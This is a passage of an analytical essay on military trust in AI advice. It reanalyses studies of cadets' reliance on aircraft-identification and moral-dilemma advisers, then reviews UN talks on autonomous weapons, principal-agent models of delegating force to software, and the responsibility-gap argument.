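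The switching rates in Kahn and colleagues' text are lower than those in their tables, at 6.5% instead of 14% for cadets and 11.6% instead of 23% for civilians, and the paper does not explain the difference. They probably divided the number of switches after each type of advice by all trials with advice, instead of only the trials with that type, and then averaged the two results. For civilians, the text gives 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice. If there were 1,000 trials with advice, half from each source, and these rates were shares of all 1,000, people switched 121 times after AI advice and 111 times after human advice. The total of 232 gives the 23% in the tables. The cadets' two rates add up to about 13%, close to but not exactly the 14% in their table.

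The tables therefore show how often people who received advice changed their answer. Cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians by either count.

The same correction applies to the cadets' response to testing. Their reported switching rates were 8.5% when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, which probably means about 17% and 9% of the relevant trials. The civilians' rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%, or about 23% for both after correction. Cadets paid almost no attention to whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

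### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust in decision-support systems. Calibration means that reliance matches reliability, but every adviser in the experiment, including the "extensively tested" ones, had a 50% chance of being right because the experimenters chose at random whether its advice was correct. Participants could not discover this because feedback stopped after the practice images. The experiment shows that cadets responded sensibly to how an adviser was described, but it did not test whether they could tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones.

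Responding to a description still has some value, since an officer who receives a new system often has little other information about it. But it also leaves people open to being misled. Patriot crews had been told by their own army to trust the system, and an army could make cadets like these rely on a poor classifier by describing it as well tested.

The cadets' skill offers another explanation for their lower switching. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. If a judge who is right 52% of the time disagrees with it, the adviser is the one in the right with probability

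(0.70 × 0.48) / (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52) ≈ 68%,

so the judge should switch. For a judge who is right 77% of the time, the probability is 41%, and the judge should not. Two people with identical and accurate beliefs about the machine should therefore behave differently when one of them is better at the task. Being right 52% of the time on a two-way choice is barely better than tossing a coin, so many civilians had good reason to take any advice on offer.

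But skill also gave the cadets more opportunities to be misled, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, civilians abandoned a right answer after wrong AI advice about 35% of the time (18.2/52) and cadets about 11% (8.3/77). The difference per opportunity would therefore be larger than the published one.

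Kahn and colleagues tried to account for skill by adjusting for practice score, along with AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Cadets still had about 0.4 times the civilians' odds of following wrong advice, and practice score did not predict these errors. This counts against skill as the whole explanation, although the practice score is a crude measure based on five images, so adjusting for it probably removes only part of skill's effect. AI background did not predict the errors either, which weakens the view that AI education protected the cadets. The regression also does not support the knowledge curve, but it could not have detected one because it tests only for a straight-line effect.

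The two groups also differed in ways that the regression leaves out. The civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets from one American academy. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time between the surveys matters little because the aircraft task requires no technological knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Surveying young civilians again would show whether the timing matters.

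Differences in effort may matter as much as any of this. The course director had invited the cadets and offered a small bonus for finishing, while the civilians took part in a large commercial survey. If a quarter of the civilians had clicked at random and the rest had behaved like cadets, the civilian switching rate would have been 23%. The civilians' practice scores are easily consistent with that much random clicking. Neither group was rewarded for correct answers, and mistakes harmed no one, so neither result shows how people behave when a mistake could bring down an airliner.

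### The missing measure of aversion

The experiment is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than its headline figures suggest. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did not follow correct advice in 44.4% of the easier AI trials, and civilians in 45.1%. By comparison, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias and was not reduced by training.

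These percentages appear to be calculated from all the easier AI trials, 516 for the cadets, although the advice was right in only about half of them, or 258. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 trials. Even if the cadets had guessed at random, their first answers would have been wrong in only about 129 of the 258 trials with correct advice. So in at least 100 of the 229 supposed refusals, the cadet must already have given the right answer and the AI agreed, which left no advice to reject.

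The choice of base also explains why the automation bias figure rises from 3.9% to 8.3% in the regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice. The aversion figure cannot be corrected in the same way, because the published counts do not separate people who rejected right advice from people who did not need it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect confidence in a first answer as well as distrust, but the counts suggest that it mostly reflects agreement with the advice.

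The design also leaves out errors of omission, such as the *Royal Majesty* crew's failure to notice that the ship was off course, because participants had no second chance to answer when they received no advice.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The study compared two populations and did not test any cadets before and after training, so the effect of a course is unknown. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A direct test would randomly assign some first-year cadets to an AI course, then give all the first-year cadets the aircraft task.

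### Does the first answer change the last one?

Everyone in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas operators at a Patriot console saw the software's label from the start. People who have stated an opinion may defend it, in which case the experiments underestimate how much operators rely on advice that appears first. Alternatively, working out their own answer first may help people spot bad advice, in which case asking operators for one would be a useful safeguard.

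In Humr and Canan's experiment with labelled images, people who first had to agree or disagree with the AI became more willing to delegate to it. The participants included 43 students at a graduate school for military officers. They were not told that the AI was right only 48% of the time, and nothing in its performance justified the extra willingness. Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more out of 100 as a decision to delegate. The difference between the two groups was larger with a cutoff of 50 or 60.

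They explain the difference with quantum probability, a set of mathematical tools from physics that some psychologists use to model judgement. If D is delegating and A is agreeing with the AI, the model gives the probability of delegating for someone who never states a view as

P(D) = P(A)P(D|A) + P(not A)P(D|not A) + I.

The first two terms are the ordinary law of total probability. The last, called interference (I), represents a mind that has not settled on agreeing or disagreeing. When the person states a view, their mind is settled and the term disappears. The formula can describe the result, but interference can be positive or negative, so without an independent way to fix its sign, the model would have fitted a fall in delegation just as well.

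The finding also does not carry over directly to the aircraft task, because Humr and Canan's participants judged the machine's answer, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. Endorsing a machine's answer could easily make people more inclined to accept its advice, while committing to their own could make them less willing to change it. Testing this would require adding a group to the aircraft experiments that sees the advice together with the image and answers once. If that group agreed with wrong advice more often, armed forces would have reason to hide a classifier's label until the operator had entered a judgement, at least when there are a few seconds to spare.

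### What serving officers say they trust

Cadets are years away from command, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article on the same October 2023 survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and says that the sample does not represent the US military.

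The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a scenario at once to estimate the effect of each. Officers read about a war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in it nine times as the details changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised it by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 over none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared human-machine control, but officers also preferred shared control to fully manual operation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

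The results show what officers care about, and that they do not simply defer to machines. The results are weaker evidence about trust, in the sense of relying on something under uncertainty, because the scenarios told officers how many people had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission. Someone who already knows the outcome is closer to approving or disapproving of a weapon than to deciding whether to rely on it. The scenarios also describe a technology that troops use in battle, while Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI in strategic deliberations, arguing that attitudes carry over between levels of war and suggesting that sceptics rerun the survey with strategic scenarios.

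Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. A commander's approval is therefore poor evidence that the commander trusts a system, and lower-ranking soldiers may depend on a system that everyone above them distrusted.

Not all young people in the military were as cautious as the West Point cadets. Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. These cadets rated imagined weapons while the West Point cadets identified aircraft, so the same person could be trusting in the survey and cautious in the experiment. Together, the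 findings are a reason not to predict people's reliance on AI from their age or military service.

One war-college officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to keep holding commanders and operators responsible, as they do when a ship runs aground, but argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not make the machine safe. Her example is F/A-18 carrier launches, during which the flight manual tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the computer flies the aircraft better. Pilots who follow that rule are right to rely heavily on automation.

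No one in the aircraft experiments had to answer to a forum, but the results affect who should answer in a real case. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with a biased operator. The cadets switched about twice as often when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested. After a mistaken strike, an inquiry would therefore need to establish who had told the operator that the system was extensively tested, and what the tests had found.

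## The Air Force Academy experiment: moral advice from a robot

Every image in the aircraft experiments had a right answer, so the researchers could count how often advice misled people. Officers also face choices that can't be scored as right or wrong, such as how many soldiers to risk in order to spare civilians. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US cadets such a choice after three months' work with a robot or a human adviser, and measured how much the adviser's recommendations influenced them. Their method comes from a dispute in moral psychology about what people do when two moral demands conflict.

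### Sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, saving several people means killing someone else. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. Most people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man. Psychologists call the choice that saves the most lives utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They call the refusal to kill deontological, after theories that put duties and prohibitions first.

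The psychologist Joshua Greene explains these answers with a dual-process account. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) divides this account into two claims, that automatic processing produces deontological judgements and that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. Kahane cautions that evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other, since the first could be true even if all moral judgement were automatic.

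Trolley problems are a poor test of such claims because each answer has several possible causes. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) give the example of people with high levels of psychopathy, who choose the utilitarian option more often than others. They care less about causing harm, but probably don't care more about saving lives. The utilitarian option also usually requires action, so a person who dislikes intervening will look like a deontologist.

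The model that Gawronski and Ng review separates consequences, norms and inaction by varying the dilemma. In one example, a hospital director decides whether to give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but kill her. In another, the director decides whether to take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life but may spread the virus. One norm forbids giving her the drug, and another requires taking her out for treatment. In both cases, the virus is either deadly to children and old people or causes only stomach cramps, which makes four versions.

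The model assumes that people follow the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N, and if they don't do that either, they choose inaction with probability I. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, the probability of acting is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

When the costs exceed the benefits, the first term disappears, so the difference between the two rates is C. If people give the drug in 47% of cases when the virus is deadly and in 17% when it causes cramps, C is 0.30. Suppose they also send the student for treatment in 45% of cases when the virus is deadly. The costs exceed the benefits here too, so the 28 points above 17% come from the norm, and N is 0.28/0.70, or 0.4.

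This precision requires answers to many dilemmas. *CAN Algorithm* argues that the original set of 24 is too small to give reliable estimates for one person. A researcher with a single dilemma, like the one the cadets answered, cannot use the model at all.

### Measuring compromises

Trolley problems also force people to choose an extreme. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a war dilemma that allows answers in between. A country certain to win a war can keep fighting conventionally, which will kill 6 million soldiers, or it can bomb the enemy's civilians until the enemy surrenders, which will kill 4 million civilians and almost no soldiers. It can also combine the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

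Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 American adults 21 versions of a war dilemma with different numbers. Each person answered the whole set twice, and the two rounds differed in who was willing to take part in the war. Of the participants, 71% chose a compromise in at least one round. The researchers then checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone whose choices imply that outcome A is better than B should not later make choices that imply the reverse. The typical person made no such errors, while simulated people who answered at random typically made 61.

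Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a "moral trade-off system", which scores the available outcomes for rightness and picks the highest. The average answers fit a score close to

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers saved and α is the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 when the soldiers were conscripts and 0.80 when they were volunteers. In the example above, the highest score comes from sparing about 2.0 million of the 4 million civilians if the soldiers are conscripts, and about 2.9 million if they are volunteers.

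The compromises are strong evidence against Greene's suggestion that the alarm people feel at killing a bystander acts as an absolute demand, which they can't weigh against anything else. Greene answered that the dual-process account does not rule out compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that no version of the account explains why the compromises were so consistent. But consistency is weaker evidence for a scoring system than they suppose. Someone who always spared half the civilians would also pass the test for consistency, apart from rounding, because that choice always gives the largest product of civilians and soldiers saved. Not everyone can have followed this rule, because people on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

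### Three months with an adviser

Tossell and colleagues randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a humanoid robot. For three months, as part of a military strategy course, the advisers helped the cadets gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre. The cadets then answered a version of the war dilemma with five options. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and no civilians (option 1) to sacrificing all the civilians and no soldiers (option 5), with three compromises in between.

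Each cadet answered three times, first before receiving any advice. The cadet then read the adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and answered again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and the cadet answered a third time. This adds a second, opposite piece of advice to the judge-advisor design of the aircraft experiments.

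| | Human adviser (21 cadets) | Robot adviser (41 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer before advice | 2 | 2 |
| Median after advice to minimise total deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Median after advice to protect civilians | 1 | 2 |
| Changed answer after the first advice | 10 (48%) | 20 (49%) |
| Of those, changed again after the second | 10 | 18 |

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers after the first advice, 16 ended where they had begun. Tossell and colleagues say that the other 14 integrated the new advice into a lasting change. According to the published counts, 34 cadets changed their answers after the second advice, all towards protecting civilians, and six of them had not moved before. In the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start and one was less so. The 19 include those six, so the remaining 13 were among the 14 and finished further from the first recommendation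 than they had started. The advice to minimise total deaths therefore had a lasting effect on one cadet at most.

Tossell and colleagues call the return a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. That fits the 16 who went back to their first answer, but it doesn't explain those who went past it. The second recommendation may simply have persuaded them.

The scale itself may have affected the answers, because a cadet who moved from option 1 to option 2 accepted civilian deaths for no visible saving in lives. Cadets saw approximate totals of 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 million deaths for the five options. These totals seem to have been rounded up, since evenly spaced options in the original dilemma would give 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 million.

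### The reasons cadets gave

After each piece of advice, Tossell and colleagues asked the cadets to explain their answers. Between the first explanation and the second, the number who mentioned total deaths or mission success fell from 29 to 17, and the number who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 20 to 35. Mentions of a soldier's duty to bear the risks of war rose from 9 to 18. Several cadets wrote that soldiers had "signed up to fight", the same consideration that led people in Guzmán and colleagues' survey to give civilians more weight.

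Tossell and colleagues report that mentions of trust in the adviser fell significantly, from 11 to 6, but the counts do not support statistical significance. On the test they name, a net fall of five can give a value of at most 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance, but they report 7.11. They also analysed only 59 of a possible 82 explanations from the robot group, so some of the apparent changes may reflect who chose to write one.

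Some cadets in the robot group wrote that they would rely on the robot's information but would not adopt its values. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in the other group doubted that the human adviser was capable of moral reasoning, although one cadet called him an idiot. Yet cadets in the two groups changed their minds equally often. People can apparently distrust a machine's morals and still act on its moral advice, at least when the advice draws attention to something they already care about, such as the number of deaths.

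Statements by cadets that they were simply obeying never made up more than 8% of the explanations. This is weak evidence about what influenced them, because people often can't identify the causes of their own judgements and may not like to admit that they deferred.

### What the design can support

All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of content from the effect of order. The second recommendation may have been more persuasive because it protected civilians, because it came last, or because the first had moved people up the scale and given them more room to move down. A cadet who starts at option 2 can move three steps up but only one step down. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would fix this problem.

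Other studies show that the direction of advice can be randomised. In *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), 356 people in Germany made a yes-or-no choice in four dilemmas, then saw advice that was randomly assigned to support or oppose their choice. The advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from another person. In the two sacrificial dilemmas, people reversed their choice in only 34 of the 277 cases where the advice opposed it. In the footbridge dilemma, 32% of those who had chosen to push the man changed their minds after opposing advice, compared with 5% of those who had refused. In the lever dilemma, the figure was 13% in both directions. Advice against killing is therefore sometimes more persuasive than advice in favour, so the content of the advice probably explains part of the cadets' second shift.

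The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so it could not measure how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 49% of the ratings changed without any advice. Almost exactly the same share of cadets changed their answers. The comparison is loose, because the cadets answered again straight away and could remember their earlier answers. Random changes would also have gone in both directions, whereas almost all the cadets who changed their answers moved in the direction advised. The recommendations, or the cadets' sense of what the experimenters wanted, must therefore have caused much of the change.

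Writing explanations could have contributed too. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports the effect in its title, and the cadets had to explain their second answer before giving their third. Some may have persuaded themselves to protect civilians again. Comparing cadets who write explanations with cadets who don't would test this.

The figures for robot and human were nearly identical, but the groups were too small to show that the two were equally persuasive. The share of cadets who moved after the first advice differed by about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25 points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. That requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Tossell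 and colleagues set the margin at 0.75 points on the five-point scale but give no result. Even a pass would have been weak evidence, because the margin is nearly as large as the effect. About half the cadets did not move, so the average shift was probably around a point or less.

Larger studies provide better evidence that the source of advice matters little. Wolff found no reliable difference between AI and human advice, and Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Neither study involved soldiers or a long working relationship. Tossell and colleagues included a three-month relationship but no comparison group with an unfamiliar adviser, so we can't tell whether the three months made any difference. The cadets also received the advice as text,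 so the robot's face and voice could have influenced them only through memory.

People's judgements on a questionnaire may also differ from their decisions. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes research in which people asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms, and more inclined to do nothing, than people asked what was acceptable. The Australian Army Research Centre has published experiments that recorded whether participants in battlefield simulations, some of them aided by image-recognition AI, chose to shoot. The researchers concluded that people may not always take the AI's data into account, so the cadets' readiness to change their judgements may not carry over to combat.

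### Whether the judgement was right

Tossell and colleagues study what influences people's moral judgements, which is a descriptive question. Data on cadets' judgements can't settle the normative question of whether those judgements are right. Calibration also has no obvious meaning here. It compares how much people rely on advice with how reliable the advice is, and a researcher can call moral advice reliable only after deciding which answers are correct.

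The results still have some bearing on the normative question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. The advisers gave the cadets no new facts, so a cadet who thought option 2 was right, then option 4, then option 2 again was wrong at least once. It is reasonable to change one's mind when someone points out a neglected consideration, but almost all the cadets who accepted the first consideration abandoned it as soon as the same adviser stressed another. This suggests that many were responding more to emphasis than to argument.

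The law also gives an officer less choice than the scale does. Guzmán and colleagues' dilemma concerns deliberately bombing civilians, which they note the Geneva Conventions prohibit. If "sacrifice" means the same in the cadets' version, the rule of distinction prohibits every option except the first, however many soldiers the others would save. That would include the compromises, and 61% of the cadets chose a compromise before receiving any advice. If the civilians would instead die as a side effect of attacks on military targets, the law requires judging whether each attack is proportionate, which nobody can do from a total for the whole war.

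One could argue that a law is bad if following it leads to 2 million more deaths. This is a serious argument in moral philosophy, but a defender of the law can answer that if armies may kill civilians whenever they calculate that doing so saves more lives, they will soon produce calculations that justify it. Neither argument permits an officer to break the law or makes a robot's recommendation a defence.

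If the recommended act counts as deliberate killing, the experiment partly tested whether future officers would resist an unlawful recommendation, and about half moved towards it. The cadets had not delegated the decision and would have had to answer for it themselves. But somebody had decided that the adviser should minimise total deaths. Armed forces that field such a system would need to record who set that goal and who checked it against the law.

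## Rules for delegating force to machines: command, control and responsibility

The cadets in the Air Force Academy experiment could refuse their adviser's recommendation. When a weapon picks its own targets, nobody can refuse its choice at the moment of the strike, so people have to set the limits beforehand. There are three competing rules for setting those limits. The US defence department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", campaigners and the ICRC want a treaty that ensures meaningful human control, and four researchers in Australia proposed "meaningful human command" in 2026.

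### What the rules require

The defence department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, and its definition of them is the most commonly cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force, but nobody has to approve each shot. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised defences against missile attacks on ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it when the military need is urgent.

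The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city need different limits. But without a definition, an outsider would find it hard to show that a particular level was inappropriate, and the department that applies the rule can also rewrite it.

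Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The expert group drafting the text, the GGE on LAWS, moved away from "meaningful". Its *Rolling text* (2025), from December, called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures for states include limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself, and making sure that people can switch it off in time.

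The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, and it refers to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for late cuts. The final text leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A month earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called on states to keep the requirements on testing and predictability, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without them. Someone who releases a weapon and does not intervene afterwards can control it only by predicting what it will do.

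The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To explain the second limit, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it after the soldiers have left.

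The report's definition covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Suppose a major releases a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, over a square ten kilometres wide. If she sets it to attack any air-defence radar, the definition covers it, because the munition identifies the radars and selects which one to hit. If she has chosen a specific group of vehicles as the target, the munition seems to fall outside the definition. The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, made this distinction shortly before states adopted the text, according to a United Nations transcript. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

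This makes the definition broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the components that make up "the weapon" may change from one strike to the next. A sensor or an analysis program could count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data to one, and might then need the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

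States also interpret the agreed text differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise the required control before the system selects a target. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that human control matters but that each state should choose its form. Under Russia's interpretation, a state could satisfy the text by having an officer switch the weapon on.

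The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some governments objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule the United States and Russia could block it. The demand for meaningful human control has therefore not become law.

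Meaningful human command is an academic proposal by Hepworth and colleagues, based on the way commanders already delegate to people. They argue that as robots become more autonomous, the human role shifts from controlling them to commanding them, and that insisting on control commits armed forces to "micro-management".

### Principal-agent theory

All three rules deal with the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied since the 1970s. A principal lets an agent make decisions because the agent has more time, skill or information, but the agent may want something different. The agent may also know things the principal does not, about the situation or about its own abilities and aims (hidden information), and the principal may be unable to see what the agent does (hidden action). The principal can screen agents beforehand, monitor them at work and sanction them afterwards, but each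 of these takes resources. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver applied the theory to governments and their generals. He predicted that officers do what civilians want more reliably when civilians can monitor them easily and the officers expect to be punished if they disobey.

A simple model shows when delegation pays. A colonel has to settle when a company will attack. Let x be the best moment, in minutes after the planned hour. She knows only that x is zero on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Her loss is the square of the number of minutes by which the attack misses the best moment. If she keeps the decision, she can do no better than the planned hour, and her expected loss is σ². The captain on the ridge can see the ground and knows x exactly, but he wants to attack b minutes later than she would, because waiting is safer for his soldiers. If she delegates,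 he attacks at x + b and she loses b². She should therefore delegate if

b² < σ².

With b = 2 and σ = 3, she loses 4 by delegating and 9 by deciding for herself, so she should delegate. She would lose 16 by delegating if the captain wanted to wait four minutes, so she should then keep the decision.

She can do better still by setting limits. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere within 5.2 minutes of the planned hour, which gives a σ of 3. Her best rule lets the captain choose any time up to 3.2 minutes after the hour. The limit affects him only when x is above 1.2, which happens 38% of the time. He then attacks at 3.2, the average of the best moments in those cases, and her expected loss is 1.3 instead of 4. Her overall expected loss falls from 4 to about 3. Rules of engagement and ceilings on expected civilian harm work similarly, because they leave the subordinate free except where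 his preferences would take him too far.

Sanctions can also narrow the gap. Suppose the colonel can find out afterwards what the best moment was, and penalizes the captain for missing it. If he minds the penalty exactly as much as he minds departing from his own preferred time, he will attack one minute late, halfway between the best moment and his preferred time, which reduces her loss to 1.

In this framework, trust is the principal's estimate that b is small, or that the agent's fear of sanctions will make it small. The principal is also the forum the agent answers to. The framework therefore offers little to a third party, such as a civilian whose house is next to the captain's objective, unless the principal cares about them.

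### Software as the agent

For a machine, b is the gap between the goal that engineers gave the software and the commander's goal, rather than a wish to keep soldiers safe. Unlike the all-knowing captain, software also makes mistakes about the situation. If those errors average zero and have a variance of τ², the condition for delegating becomes b² + τ² < σ². With b = 2 and σ = 3, the colonel should delegate only if τ² is below 5.

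The colonel may not know b either. Suppose testing leaves it equally likely that b is 0 or 4. The average is still 2, but the expected loss is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, twice as much as before. If τ² is 2, the total is 10 and she should decide for herself. Doubt about a system's aim is therefore a reason not to delegate, even when the average estimate stays the same. Testing in realistic conditions is the main way to reduce that doubt, which is why the ICRC fought for the predictability clause.

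Software is in some ways easier to monitor than a captain, because it can log every step and does not slack off when nobody is looking. But a log helps only if someone can understand it in time. Hidden action also remains a problem with the operator who checks the machine, because a commander may not know whether the operator examined a recommendation or just clicked "approve".

The theory fits worst on sanctions. Engineers can repair a system by retraining it after a bad strike, but they cannot deter it, because the prospect of a court martial does not change what a fielded munition does. Deterrence has to work on people, such as the contractor who skimps on testing or the officer who approves the weapon for a setting it does not suit. If researchers treat the supplier as the agent and the software as the supplier's work, most of the theory applies again. The hidden action is then how carefully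 the supplier tested its product, and the sanction is the loss of a contract.

The condition also leaves out time pressure, which is why Patriot crews used automatic mode against Scuds. Adding a penalty for delay, d, gives b² + τ² < σ² + d, but a researcher who can choose d afterwards can make any decision look rational. To test the model, researchers would have to estimate all four terms before observing what commanders delegate. Exercises would allow this if the staff recorded what the commander would have chosen, what the system chose and which choice turned out best. Even then, squared loss is a crude measure when one kind of error kills civilians and another wastes a missile.

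### Mission command

Western armed forces use mission command rather than relying mainly on monitoring and sanctions to control subordinates. Under this approach, which goes back to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, the commander states an intent, which covers the purpose of an operation, its method and the result wanted. Subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues quote the Australian doctrine that orders should specify "what not how" and that subordinates have a duty to use their initiative. NATO has made mission command its overall philosophy of command, although armies differ widely in how far they practise it.

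In the model's terms, mission command is meant to shrink b before the operation starts, through shared training and a shared understanding of the purpose. It also lets subordinates depart from an instruction that no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross. The convoy turns towards a ford two kilometres upstream, and the radio is dead. A good lieutenant moves to the ford, but a system with the parameter "defend this bridge" follows it literally and stays at the bridge.

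Newer software weakens part of this contrast. Language models can work out the purpose of an order given in ordinary words, so one of them might well suggest the ford. But a commander also trusts a lieutenant because she knows how he trained, he shares the danger, and he will have to justify his decision to her afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, because it depends on the machine's role.

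However, the December 2025 Geneva draft also asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That rules out the initiative that mission command demands of a lieutenant. Türkiye read the corresponding paragraph of the final report as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. Under that reading, a drone could choose its own route to the bridge but probably could not abandon the bridge for the ford. Armed forces have centuries of experience in judging which lieutenants they can trust to reinterpret orders, but almost none in judging software. If they adopted meaningful human command in full, they would have to decide whether they want machines that reinterpret orders.

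Under Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. A commander who delegates authority remains accountable, so a colonel still answers for what her lieutenant does. Philosophers have argued for two decades about a separate question, whether she could fairly be blamed for what a machine does.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots".

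1. A person deserves blame for a death only if that person could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. Sometimes neither the designers, the commander nor the operator of a learning weapon can foresee or control whom it kills.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the deaths it causes.
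5. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can take responsibility for each killing.
6. Therefore, using such weapons is wrong.

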